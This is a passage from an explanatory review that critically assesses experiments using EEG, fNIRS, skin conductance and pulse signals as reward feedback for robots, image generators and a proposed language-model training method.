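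Neither experiment relied much on the observer's knowledge of the task. In Vukelić's experiment, before each movement of the arm, a green arrow on the screen showed the observer the correct direction, which a search program had calculated. A mismatch between the arrow and the movement could therefore evoke the response even in someone who did not know how to get the block round the wall.

The same project also compared electrode types in a larger test, in which 16 people each watched the arm make 500 movements, a fifth of them wrong. EEGNet reached an AUC of 0.91 with conventional gel electrodes and 0.84 with dry electrodes, which are much quicker to fit. The three people in the learning experiment wore the dry cap, and EEGNet scored below 0.84 for all of them. Half of the movements in their calibration were wrong, which may partly explain the lower scores, because frequent errors evoke weaker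 responses.

### Borrowed recordings

The arm studies from Korea University reused EEG recordings from a public dataset. The dataset came from the work of Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), who had proposed in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* that EEG could be used to assess a robot's actions without stopping the interaction for a questionnaire. It contained recordings of 12 people who had observed a real robot behave unexpectedly. The Korean group used these recordings to reward a different robot, a simulated arm that had to pick up a red can and put it down at a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread.

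*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, from July 2025, trains a robot arm using recordings from 12 people. For each person, it trains EEGNet on the other 11 and feeds that person's recordings through it during the arm's training. It compares this arm with one that had only a sparse reward for success and penalties for collisions, and with one that also had a dense, hand-made reward for staying close to an ideal path.

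| Success rate | Steps 0–50,000 | 50,000–100,000 | 100,000–150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Brain feedback added | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Dense reward | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The companion paper from November 2025, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, describes a similar task with 250,000 training steps. The arm with the sparse reward succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Brain feedback raised this to 37 per cent at a weight of 0.3, the best of five, but lowered it to 14 per cent at 0.5, the highest weight.

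Both success rates have large standard deviations, 0.45 for the 37 per cent and 0.38 for the 22 per cent. Because a success rate must lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.48 when the mean is 0.37. A value of 0.45 therefore means that the arm nearly always succeeded in some evaluations and nearly always failed in others. If the 22 per cent is the mean of five independent training runs, the number the group used per condition, its standard error is about 0.17, which is more than the 0.15 gained by adding brain feedback.

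The best weight for the brain term also differed between the two papers. The July experiment tested weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the highest returns. In November, performance was already falling at 0.4. The reward formulas differ, with 1 − *p* in July and 0.5 − *p* in November, and so does the length of training. Either difference could matter, but the results vary so much that the best weight may be partly luck. The November paper attributes the poor result at 0.5 to amplified decoder noise, which made the arm overcautious. Collisions were indeed fewest at that weight, averaging 1.86 against 2.54 with the sparse reward, but their standard deviation was 15.

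### Which epoch belongs to which action?

In a live experiment, the observer's brain responds to the agent's own action. In the arm studies, the brain responses were to another robot and were recorded before the simulated arm existed, so the experimenters have to decide which recorded epoch to use when the simulated arm moves.

None of the papers gives the rule for pairing a bad move by the simulated arm with a response to an error. The July paper describes a buffer that fed "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder, and Kim repeats the description in her thesis. The November paper comes closest, with epochs that "are streamed sequentially", but both phrases describe only the timing of the data stream.

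The result depends entirely on this. Suppose the decoder's error probability averages *m*_E = 0.7 for epochs recorded after errors and *m*_C = 0.3 for epochs recorded after correct actions, and that a share π = 0.2 of the recorded epochs follow errors. If the epochs simply arrive in their recorded order, the July formula pays the arm an average of

$$1 - [\pi\, m_E + (1-\pi)\, m_C] = 1 - (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.62$$

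for every action, good or bad. The arm receives a constant plus noise, and no amount of training can extract a preference from it.

Suppose instead that the simulator first classifies the arm's move as good or bad, for example by its distance from the ideal path, and then draws an EEG epoch from the matching class. Good moves now earn an average reward of 0.7 and bad moves 0.3. The arm can learn from that, but the simulator supplies the information about which moves are good, and the EEG only adds realistic noise. In effect, the arm would be training on a degraded version of the dense reward, and the gap between 0.39 and 0.54 would roughly measure how much the noise impairs learning.

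The jump from 0.00 to 0.39 is easier to explain if the group matched epochs by class. The smaller and less certain gain in November fits either procedure, because random rewards can also change how an agent explores. Rerunning the experiment with shuffled epochs would show how much of the gain depends on the matching.

Giving each of 150,000 steps its own 2-second epoch would take 83 hours of EEG, so whichever rule the group used, they must have reused the recordings heavily or rewarded only some of the steps.

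Both procedures also undermine the papers' larger claim that the feedback aligned the arm with what people want. The July paper attributes the arm's longer routes to an implicit human preference for keeping clear of obstacles. But nobody saw this arm move, and the group measured its routes against their own definition of an ideal path. Late in training, the arm's path efficiency was 0.59, almost the same as the 0.60 of the arm that had no brain feedback.

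### Blood-oxygen recordings with the actions attached

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University (2025) avoided the matching problem by storing each brain recording together with what the agent was doing at the time. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, they recorded fNIRS from the foreheads of 25 people as they either watched or controlled an agent in one of three tasks: placing a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between flags, or playing the obstacle game Flappy Bird.

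When people only watched, the agent played well until a random "point of failure" and then badly for the rest of the episode. The robot arm could fail in two ways. In its suboptimal state, it moved smoothly to the wrong place, and in its worst state, it jerked about and dropped or threw the cube.

The group report an average F1 score of 67 per cent for telling optimal behaviour from the rest and 46 per cent for three levels of performance. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, with sensitivity:

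$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

These scores come from decoders that had already been trained on other data from the same people. On new people, the two-class decoders scored between 44 and 54 per cent and the three-class decoders between 26 and 33, against reported chance levels of 50 and 33 per cent, so almost nothing they had learned carried over.

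Santaniello and colleagues then fine-tuned each decoder on a fifth of the new person's data and report improvements of 17 per cent for two classes and 41 per cent for three. These are relative gains from a very low base. In their results table, the three-class average rises from 0.29 to 0.41. The two-class average rises from 0.49 to 0.55, which is nearer 13 per cent than 17, and remains close to chance.

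Leakage may also have inflated the scores for familiar people. The decoders read 5- to 7-second windows that started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, and once an episode turned bad, it stayed bad. If the group split windows at random, a decoder could have scored well by recognising the episode. The regression results are consistent with leakage. Across the three tasks, the regressors explained an average of about 77 per cent of the variance in performance when familiar people only watched, but they could not generalise to new people. Large individual differences in blood flow could produce the same pattern, so it does not prove leakage.

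In the robot study of July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues used recordings from 21 of these people to train a new arm on the cube task. Each stored step contained the state, the action, the task reward and the brain signal, so the learner could replay the step with the matching brain response. As described in the earlier comparison of algorithms, using the signal to change action values helped, but using it to change the reward had almost no effect.

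This seems to conflict with the Korean results, where the brain signal was used in the reward and appeared to help a great deal. The size of the adjustment may explain the difference. The Tufts group added the typical reward for the decoded class of step, good or bad. If the task's own reward is nearly the same for both classes, as is usual with sparse rewards, the two typical values are nearly equal and the adjustment barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

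The controls are better than in the other experiments. The baseline agent received the same stored steps without the brain adjustment, so the extra data alone cannot explain the gain. The group also deliberately flipped some of the decoder's labels. As they flipped more, the benefit of changing action values shrank back towards the baseline. The reward condition, which had shown no benefit, did not change.

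When the group flipped two-class labels half the time, which left no information in them, the agent still did about as well as with three-class labels. Three-class labels usually beat the baseline in the watching condition, so some of the gain may come from the adjustment itself, regardless of what the decoder detected.

The signal helped most when the agent received the stored steps at the start of training. It helped somewhat if the agent had already reached a 20 per cent success rate, and not at all after that.

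The decoder's labels may also have been more accurate than they would be in use. The group trained the decoder on all the available participants' data, and the learner then replayed steps from those same people. If any of those steps were in the training set, the decoder probably labeled them more accurately than its F1 scores suggest.

A deeper limitation is that the labels describe the agent's performance, not the observer's judgment of it. For the continuous version, a program measured how far each action was from those that ten near-optimal policies would have chosen, and the decoder learned to predict that distance from blood flow in the observer's brain. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed observers would agree with a near-optimal policy, and did not check. A robot could also be trained to copy the ten policies directly, without any brain signals.

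### Live and replayed feedback

All of these agents did most of their learning with nobody watching. They differ in how closely the brain labels were tied to the agent's own behaviour and in who decided what counted as an error when the decoder was calibrated.

| Experiment | What people watched | Who or what defined an error |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Prepared runs in the same maze | The known best moves in a simpler game |
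| Akinola and colleagues | The robot as it learned from them | A shortest-path program |
| Vukelić and colleagues | The arm as it learned from them | A shortest-path program |
| Korea University arm studies | A different, real robot | The experimenters who planted its errors |
| Tufts robot study | The same kind of arm, under another policy or their own control | Near-optimal policies |

Replay lets researchers compare ten algorithms on identical brain data, repeat a run with different random seeds and add noise in measured amounts, none of which is practical with a live participant. The Tufts noise test would have taken weeks of live sessions. A replay that keeps each response with its action is a good test of whether an algorithm tolerates a decoder that is right 65 per cent of the time.

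However, a live observer's response would probably change as the simulated arm made more mistakes, while a recorded response stays the same size. Drawing epochs by class also gives every wrong move the same range of responses, although people miss small errors and react strongly to large ones.

Recorded labels also cover only the situations that came up during recording. A trained agent reaches situations that the untrained agent never did, and there the reward model or guide has to extrapolate. In the experiments of Akinola and Vukelić, the agent relies on the task reward at that point, which is safe as long as the task reward describes what people want. If it doesn't, someone would have to watch the agent again late in training. None of these groups brought their observers back to watch the trained agent or asked them whether they liked what it did.

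## Brain measures of satisfaction with generated images and text

Systems that use EEG to evaluate generated images and text look for signs of interest or approval as well as for error responses. When a robot arm moves away from its target, a clear mistake becomes visible at a particular moment, but a generated picture or paragraph often has no such moment. The viewer may need several seconds to take it in, and two people can disagree about it without either being wrong.

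### Steering a generator by relevance

Some search engines use relevance feedback, in which the user marks a few results as relevant and the engine shifts the query towards them. Brain relevance feedback replaces the marks with decoded EEG. Michiel Spapé, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, described an early version for text to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. As people read Wikipedia, the system classified words as relevant or irrelevant to their topic, searched with the relevant ones and suggested more articles.

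The group later applied the idea to pictures. *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic face. Thirty-one people watched a rapid series of these faces while looking for one feature, such as blond hair or a smile. Matching faces evoked a larger P300, a positive wave towards the back of the head that grows when something is rare, attended or relevant to the task. The difference peaked at 2.36 microvolts after 464 milliseconds, and the decoders had a mean AUC of 0.79.

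To make a new face, the software averages the latent vectors of the faces that the decoder classified as relevant:

$$\hat z = \frac{\sum_i y_i z_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the latent vector of face *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for "relevant" and 0 for "irrelevant". Suppose 20 of 70 faces are blond and the decoder has a sensitivity and specificity of 72 per cent. It flags about 14 blond faces and 14 others as relevant. About half of the flagged faces are therefore blond, compared with 29 per cent of the full set, so the average moves towards blond. Their other features vary and largely cancel out.

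One to three months later, the participants returned for a double-blind test. For each feature, they saw one face made from their "relevant" responses, one made from their "irrelevant" responses and 20 made with shuffled labels, and picked every face that matched the feature. They chose the "relevant" faces 90 per cent of the time, the "irrelevant" faces 2.5 per cent and the shuffled faces 42.3 per cent. The shuffled faces are a good control because each is an average of the same number of latent vectors. However, Kangassalo and colleagues simulated the feedback afterwards from the recordings, so the generator did not adapt while people watched.

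A decoder could in principle respond to how blond hair looks rather than to whether the viewer is looking for it. In *Brain-Supervised Image Editing*, Davis, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2022) compared brain responses to the same dark-haired faces when people were looking for dark hair and when they were looking for blond hair. The responses differed, so the signal depends on the viewer's goal. They also used labels decoded from brain responses to find directions in latent space that make a face older or add a smile, and report that these edits were about as good as edits based on manual labels. But they had trained the decoder on the manual labels, so the method still required manual labelling.

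The dataset *EEGFaceSem* (November 2026) pairs EEG from 30 people with the latent vectors of the faces they saw. The number, sexes and ages of the participants exactly match those in the image-editing study, so these are probably the same recordings rather than a replication.

### Attractive faces

People can look for blond hair without liking it, so Spapé and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to pay attention to faces they found attractive, then generated a new face for each volunteer from the decoded responses. The University of Helsinki reports that in a double-blind test against matched control images, the results matched people's preferences with over 80 per cent accuracy. Press reports disagree on the exact figure. Wells gives 83 per cent in *Why A.I. knows who you find attractive better than you do*, while New Atlas gives 87.

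The controls make it unlikely that participants were simply being kind about every picture. That was a real possibility, since Yale Scientific's *Beauty is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that they avoided being rude about the faces even after learning how the images were made.

It is less clear how personal the faces were. Spapé told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the faces generated for men were remarkably similar, while those generated for women varied more. If the faces for men were nearly interchangeable, one generic face might have pleased most of the men. Showing each man a face generated for another man would test this. The GAN had also learned from celebrity photographs, which project leader Tuukka Ruotsalo says makes the results harder to personalise.

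*Reading Attraction in the Brain* (2021), a commentary on the study, objects that the generator would have worked just as well if people had swiped left or right on the same faces. The researchers hoped EEG would bypass the social expectations that influence deliberate choices, but they did not compare EEG with swiping.

*Contradicted by the Brain* (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2022) offers some evidence that brain responses and reported preferences can differ. In the experiment, 31 people viewed 240 generated faces at two per second, counted the attractive ones and then selected them from a page of thumbnails. Their EEG varied with how strongly they said they preferred a face. For about half of the participants, a classifier could also distinguish faces the group ranked high from those it ranked low, even when that participant had reported no preference.

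Davis and colleagues suggest that EEG reveals preferences people do not report. A simpler explanation may be that the faces many people like are also more striking, since the P300 grows with attention. Participants might also have considered counting a popular face and decided against it. Because they were counting attractive faces, those faces became targets, much like blond hair in the earlier task. This makes it hard to separate liking a face from noticing that it might be a target.

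Pooling several people's responses would average out some of the noise. *Cross-Subject EEG Feedback for Implicit Image Generation (2024)* describes a system that steers face generation this way, using recordings from 30 people. For matters of taste, though, pooling would also move the result towards what the group likes.

### A satisfaction decoder for generated images

In March 2026, Zhang, Shen and colleagues, mainly at Shandong University, put an EEG decoder in a loop with current image generators in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. They recorded EEG from ten healthy people for 130 trials each. In each trial, the participant read a prompt for 5 seconds, saw it with the resulting image for 3 seconds and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Participants then rated the image again, and the researchers discarded trials on which the two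 ratings disagreed.

The training labels are the viewer's own judgments, an improvement on the robot experiments, in which the experimenter decided what counted as an error. The best decoder, a pretrained EEG network called LaBraM, was 80.68 per cent accurate on balanced data, compared with 77.85 per cent for a support vector machine and 70.20 per cent for EEGNet.

These accuracies are well above chance but probably higher than a user would get. Discarding inconsistent ratings removes the images people were unsure about, which a deployed decoder would also have to handle. Calibration took an hour of trials, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance is still limited without calibration for each person.

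The decoder also depends on a button press for its timing. It reads the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press, which helps to exclude activity from the hand movement. But the intended users include people with ALS who may be unable to press a button, and the software would need another way to find the right two seconds for them. Users who can press the button don't need the decoder to find their answer, because the press already gives it.

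It's also unclear what the decoder detects. Zhang and colleagues refer to research on the ERN, but their support vector machine used only frequencies from 8 to 45 cycles per second, which excludes most of the slow waves that ErrP decoders rely on. Accuracy fell most, to 75.88 per cent, when they removed the frontal electrodes, which they take as a sign of evaluation in the prefrontal cortex. But frontal electrodes also pick up eye movements and frowns, and the preprocessing they describe includes no step to remove either. Frowns could still be a useful sign of dissatisfaction, but a camera could detect them without EEG.

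The decoder might also rely on the content of the images. If people were usually dissatisfied with pictures containing text, for example, it could learn how the brain responds to text instead of to dissatisfaction. Showing the same image after two prompts, only one of which it fits, would be a good test of this.

### Selection or rewriting?

In the live loop, the decoder estimates the probability that the viewer is satisfied. If it is at least 0.5, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, a multimodal language model critiques the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator produces another image, up to five times. The EEG determines only whether to continue, and the changes come from the language model.

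Five people judged the first and final images. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share they found satisfactory rose from 64.76 to 92.38 per cent. Results improved for all seven generators, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much the EEG contributed, because the final images had also benefited from up to five prompt rewrites. Neither the article nor its appendix includes a condition in which the prompt is rewritten always or at random.

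To estimate what the EEG could have contributed, suppose that rewriting does not help, so each new image is as likely to satisfy as the first, and that the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, the decoder then accepts a satisfactory image on 0.65 × 0.8 = 52 per cent of attempts and an unsatisfactory one on 0.35 × 0.2 = 7 per cent, so about 88 per cent of accepted images are satisfactory. The loop can be more accurate than the decoder because it can reject several images in a row, whereas correcting a robot's choice between two options can never be. The last column gives the same calculation for each generator.

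| Image generator | First image satisfactory | After the loop | Calculated, if rewriting does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33% | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 70% |
| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55% | 92% | 83% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |

So selection by an 80 per cent accurate decoder could account for much of the gain. But the calculation overestimates how much selecting with EEG would help, because it treats every attempt as independent. One prompt asks for seven ice cubes and three coins, and a generator that miscounts them once will probably miscount them again.

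The opposite explanation is that the EEG contributed nothing and the rewriting alone produced the improvement. Replacing the decoder with a coin toss could not have produced the GPT-4o result, because it would have kept half of the first images. Even if every rewritten image had been satisfactory, the success rate would have reached only 82 per cent. Always rewriting could have produced the result if 92 per cent of the rewritten images were satisfactory, so it is the most important missing control. Another would let the language model decide when to stop, since it already inspects each image for defects and does not need EEG to do so.

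Zhang and colleagues report that scores rose steadily over five rounds and take this as evidence that the EEG guided the improvement. Repeated criticism and rewriting could produce the same rise without the EEG. The appendix also gives the strongest generators a success rate of around 70 to 75 per cent, which matches neither the rate for their first images nor the rate for their final ones in the main results.

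Whatever caused the gain, it does not carry over to later requests, because the weights of the image generator and the language model stay the same. A user who enters the same prompt the next day starts again from the same kind of first image. The EEG controls how much computation the system uses for each request, but it does not serve as a reward for training.

### A proposal to train language models on brain signals

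*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, January 2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would use brain signals in training. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. Maël Donoso works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne.

It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting language models to people's preferences. In RLHF, people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well. Donoso adds a brain term, *B*, to what the model tries to maximise:

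$$J = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \alpha B\,] - \beta D$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers, and *D* measures how far the new model has drifted from the original. The weights α and β set how much the brain term and the drift count.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 0.6 and another 0.5, their brain terms are −0.2 and +0.1, and α is 0.5. Ignoring the drift penalty, the totals are 0.50 and 0.55, so the brain term reverses the order. Such reversals are the main reason to include the brain term, but they help only if the brain signal matches what the person would prefer on reflection more closely than the rating does. Donoso also suggests less drastic uses, such as giving more weight to confident ratings.

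Donoso most wants signals from brain regions involved in valuing things, including the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can record activity in both, but raters would have to lie still in an expensive scanner. Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little extra, but EEG mainly records the cortex and locates activity poorly, so it is badly suited to the signals the proposal depends on. Activity in a region also does not identify a single mental process, as Donoso acknowledges.

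The amount of data needed is unknown, but at the Shandong group's pace of 28 seconds per trial, 10,000 judgements would take 78 hours to record. A yes-or-no decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time provides at most 0.28 bits per judgement, far less than a key press. If raters press keys anyway, EEG is worth recording only if it contains information their answers leave out.

During training, the language model would also produce far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner or an EEG cap, so a second model would have to predict *B* for most of them, and its mistakes would affect the reward. Donoso suggests starting with existing models that predict brain activity from text, then adding EEG to rating sessions that companies already run, and collecting dedicated data later. The first step requires no new brain recordings, but Donoso concedes that the existing models may not have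 learned the signals involved in valuation.

The revised paper cites the Shandong experiment as possible early evidence for the approach. The experiment supports the claim that EEG can help predict a person's rating of an image, but it did not test whether a model can learn from such predictions.

No later study appears to have trained a language model on a reward decoded from brain signals. Donoso cites several studies that used brain recordings to make language models represent meaning more as people do, but a model can do this without producing answers people like.

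## Skin conductance, pulse and heart rate as rewards

A finger sensor or chest strap is cheaper and easier to wear than an EEG cap, so some researchers have looked for reward signals outside the brain. Sweat glands, blood vessels and the heart respond to the autonomic nervous system, which works without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch dominates at rest. Signs of sympathetic activity give a rough measure of arousal, meaning how stirred up a person is.

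### Sweat, blood vessels and the heart

*Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* (Posada-Quintero and Chon, 2020) compares sweat ducts to variable resistors wired in parallel. When sympathetic nerves activate the glands, sweat rises in more of the ducts and the skin conducts better. The glands on the palms and soles respond more to psychological events than to heat. Skin conductance has a slowly changing level, with brief responses on top of it. Only sympathetic nerves control the glands, so the signal is easier to interpret than heart rate, which depends on both sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves.

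Sympathetic nerves also narrow the small arteries in the skin. Each heartbeat then pushes less blood into the finger, and the pulse wave recorded by an optical sensor shrinks. This effect is usually strongest at the fingertip and much weaker at the forehead and ear, according to *From classic to cutting-edge*, a review of methods for studying breathing during sleep.

The vagus nerve, part of the parasympathetic branch, slows the heart within a second. Sympathetic nerves speed it up, but this takes about 2.5 seconds according to *Transient autonomic responses during sustained attention* and more than 5 seconds according to *A healthy heart is not a metronome*. When people are warned that they will soon have to act, their heart slows briefly, speeds up for several beats and slows again. A reward based on heart rate could therefore change sign depending on when the software takes the reading.

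Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, tends to fall under stress, but estimating it takes longer still. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* describes an experiment with 467 people in which Baek and colleagues could estimate average heart rate from 10 seconds of recording, but needed between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes for measures of variability. *Is Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Valid in Non-static Conditions?* (Kim, Seok and Shin, 2021) included exercise and recovery, and found that these measures needed between 30 seconds and four minutes.

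| Signal | Typical delay after an event |
|---|---|
| Skin conductance response | Starts after 1–5 s and peaks 0.5–5 s later |
| Narrowing of arteries | Starts after about 1 s and peaks before 3 s |
| Slowing of the heart | Under 1 s |
| Speeding up of the heart | 2.5 s to more than 5 s |
| Heart rate variability | 20 s to 4.5 min of recording |

The figures for arteries come from *Noninvasive characterization of peripheral sympathetic activation across sensory stimuli* (Xu, Anai and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 20 young men received painful and cold stimuli on their forearms. The delay also depends on the event. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, skin conductance began to rise an average of 2 seconds after the start of one video and 4 seconds after the start of another.

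### Which move caused the response?

Suppose a robot makes one move per second, and every wrong move raises the observer's skin conductance after 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds, with equal probability. Any of the five moves before a rise may have caused it, so the software splits a reward of −1 equally among them. A wrong move therefore receives −0.2 for the rise it caused. If 20 per cent of moves are wrong, rises caused by neighbouring errors add an average of −0.16 to every move. Right moves then average −0.16 and wrong moves −0.36.

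The gap is 0.2, but it would be 1 if the software could match every response to its cause. The robot needs about six tries of each kind of move for the gap to be twice its standard error, even though this imaginary observer reacts to every error and to nothing else. Real observers would miss some errors and sometimes react when there was none.

Averaging also fails to separate moves that always occur together. If the robot brakes one second after every swerve and only the swerve alarms the observer, braking still gets four fifths as much blame as the swerve. Akalin and Loutfi (2021, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*) add that people's spontaneous signals change only gradually, which affects how long the robot takes to learn.

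An agent can work around the delay by acting so slowly that each response has only one possible cause. Another option is to predict arousal from the situation, so that the agent can receive a reward immediately and without a person present.

### A car trained on drivers' pulses

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the second approach. Four licensed drivers each drove a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. A neural network learned to estimate pulse amplitude, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the car's camera image. It predicted low amplitudes, a sign of stress, near walls and in tight turns. In one recording, the driver's pulse amplitude began to fall before the car hit a wall, so the signal can warn of a collision as well as follow one.

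An agent then drove the car without a person. At each step it received the reward

$$\hat r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde r$$

where *r* is the task reward, *r̃* is the predicted pulse amplitude and λ sets the balance between them. The task reward was the car's speed, its distance from the start or 10 points for reaching a goal, and a collision cost 10 points and ended the episode. In the goal task, *r* is zero on most steps. With λ = 0.25, a view down an open corridor with a predicted amplitude of 0.8 then earns 0.6, and a view of a nearby wall with an amplitude of 0.3 earns 0.225.

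Over ten training runs per setting, agents with a suitable mixture of task and pulse rewards learned faster than agents with the task reward alone (λ = 1) on all three tasks. The best weight varied between tasks, but mid-range values such as 0.25 worked well. At low λ the agent became over-cautious and stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried changing the weight over time, so that the predicted pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode and a share of 1/*N* in episode *N*. On the speed task, an agent trained this way went longer without crashing than one with λ fixed at 0.25.

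Part of the benefit may have come from an offset in the reward that had nothing to do with the drivers. The predicted amplitude is never negative, so it has the same kind of offset as some of the EEG rewards. If it averages 0.5 and λ is 0.25, the car receives an average of 0.375 for every step it survives, even if the predictions are meaningless. Replacing the network's output with a constant 0.5 would show how much of the improvement came from this offset.

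McDuff and Kapoor ran a different control, which replaced the predicted pulse with a reward based on distance to the wall, 1 − e^(−distance). The pulse-based agent collected more reward and drove for longer. The wall reward also gives the car more reward the longer it survives, so rewarding survival doesn't by itself explain the difference, although the two rewards may have had different averages. The wall reward is also a weak comparison because it rises from 0.63 at a distance of 1 to 0.95 at a distance of 3 and then barely changes. McDuff and Kapoor suggest that the network had learned about context, such as the danger of turning at high speed, but if it received single images, as their description implies, it had little information about speed.

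The main results use the network trained on the first driver, which had the highest test error of the four. Its typical error was 0.189 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.339 for random predictions. Random predictions are easy to beat, and whether the network also beat a constant prediction depends on how the random ones were generated. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would have given an error of 0.178, slightly better than the network's. If they were shuffled real values, the best constant prediction would have given 0.24, which would mean the network did learn something about this driver. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks, two of which had errors of only about 0.10.

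Predicting the signal also doesn't remove the delay from the training data, because the researchers matched each image with the pulse recorded at the same moment. If the arteries take almost 3 seconds to respond fully, the strongest reaction to a scene is paired with an image recorded nearly 60 frames later. The mismatch matters less when the driver anticipates the danger or the view changes slowly.

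The drivers were also reacting to their own driving. They never watched the agent, so the experiment did not test whether its style would have made them calmer as passengers.

### Arousal has no direction

Rewarding low arousal makes sense in a maze where the main cause of arousal is the risk of a crash, but it could be the wrong goal elsewhere. Let *v* be how pleasant an event is, from −1 to 1, and suppose that arousal equals |*v*|. A terrifying event (*v* = −1) and a delightful one (*v* = 1) then both produce an arousal of 1, and a dull one (*v* = 0) produces 0. An agent that minimises arousal therefore avoids delightful events as well as terrifying ones, and an agent that maximises it may pursue either.

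Physical and mental effort raise arousal too. *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* lists emotion, mental load, attention and stress among the processes that skin conductance reflects. The title of *Autonomic Nervous System Responses During Perception of Masked Speech May Reflect Constructs other than Subjective Listening Effort* suggests a similar ambiguity when people strain to follow speech.

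Combining several sensors does not necessarily supply the missing direction. In *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, skin conductance rose with more arousing material, as expected, but heart rate fell. An agent that used a rising heart rate as its only measure of arousal would have rated the most arousing material as the least arousing.

The designer therefore has to decide in advance what arousal means in the task. This requires a larger assumption than using the error-related potential (ErrP), which at least occurs after the observer sees something unexpected.

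### A spider adjusted to a target

Rewarding an agent for keeping arousal near a target level often works better than rewarding it for raising or lowering arousal. In exposure therapy, people with a phobia face what they fear in gradually increasing amounts until the fear fades. A therapist using virtual spiders wants the patient to be somewhat anxious. An agent that minimised arousal would keep the spider small and far away, and one that maximised it could terrify the patient.

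Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2025), in *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a target live, in an experiment they describe more fully in *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (2024). Twenty-two people without the phobia wore a virtual-reality headset and watched a spider. Every 20 seconds, a Q-learning agent could change one of its six features: how it moved, how much it moved, its distance, size, hairiness and colour. The agent's reward depended on the person's skin conductance level, scaled from 0 to 10, and peaked at the target. The rewards in their worked example closely fit the formula

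$$r = 2e^{-(x-x^{*})^{2}/29} - 1$$

where *x* is the measured level and *x*\* the target. With a target of 7, a level of 4 earns 0.47, a level of 7 earns 1, and a level of 10 earns 0.47 again. The agent therefore has as much reason to calm an overexcited person as to rouse a bored one.

The target was 3 for the first 140 seconds and 7 for the next 140. Each person also had a session in which fixed rules adjusted the spider, and half had that session first. The table gives the average squared distance from the target, so lower is better.

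| Measure and phase | Q-learning | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, target 3 | 3.31 | 2.63 |
| Skin conductance, target 7 | 6.82 | 22.34 |
| Reported distress (0–100), target 30 | 367 | 273 |
| Reported distress (0–100), target 70 | 891 | 1,538 |

The two methods did not differ reliably in the low phase. In the high phase, skin conductance was typically 2.6 points from the target with Q-learning and 4.7 with the rules. Reported distress moved the same way, which is evidence that the signal tracked something people felt. The agent still did not consistently reach the high-phase target of 7, and the average level was between 4 and 6.

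Part of the shortfall may come from the scale. Zero on the scale was each person's lowest reading in a relaxing scene, but 10 was fixed at 20 microsiemens for everyone. Someone with a baseline of 2 microsiemens and a maximum of 10 could never score above 4.4, however frightened they were.

It is less clear that the agent won by learning what frightened each person, because each session had time for only about 14 of the 486 possible spiders. If the agent started with no knowledge, it could have learned very little about most of them.

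The rules may also have been too mild. They set each of the spider's features according to the current level minus the target, divided by 10. In the high phase the target was 7, so this figure could not fall below −0.7. But under the published thresholds, the spider jumps or comes very close only when the figure is below −0.7, and is large or black only when it is below −0.8. Taken literally, the rules could never produce any of these features in the high phase. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues do give an example in which the rules make the spider jump, so their program may have been more flexible than the thresholds. A spider that became more threatening on a fixed schedule would have been a useful control.

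Their argument for personalization comes from a separate analysis. They found the spider that produced each person's highest reading and sorted these spiders into eight groups. People reacted most strongly to spiders from their own group, but this is almost guaranteed, because each person's group includes their own highest reading. Of the 22 people, 19 belonged to groups whose typical spider jumped, so jumping may have worked for nearly everyone.

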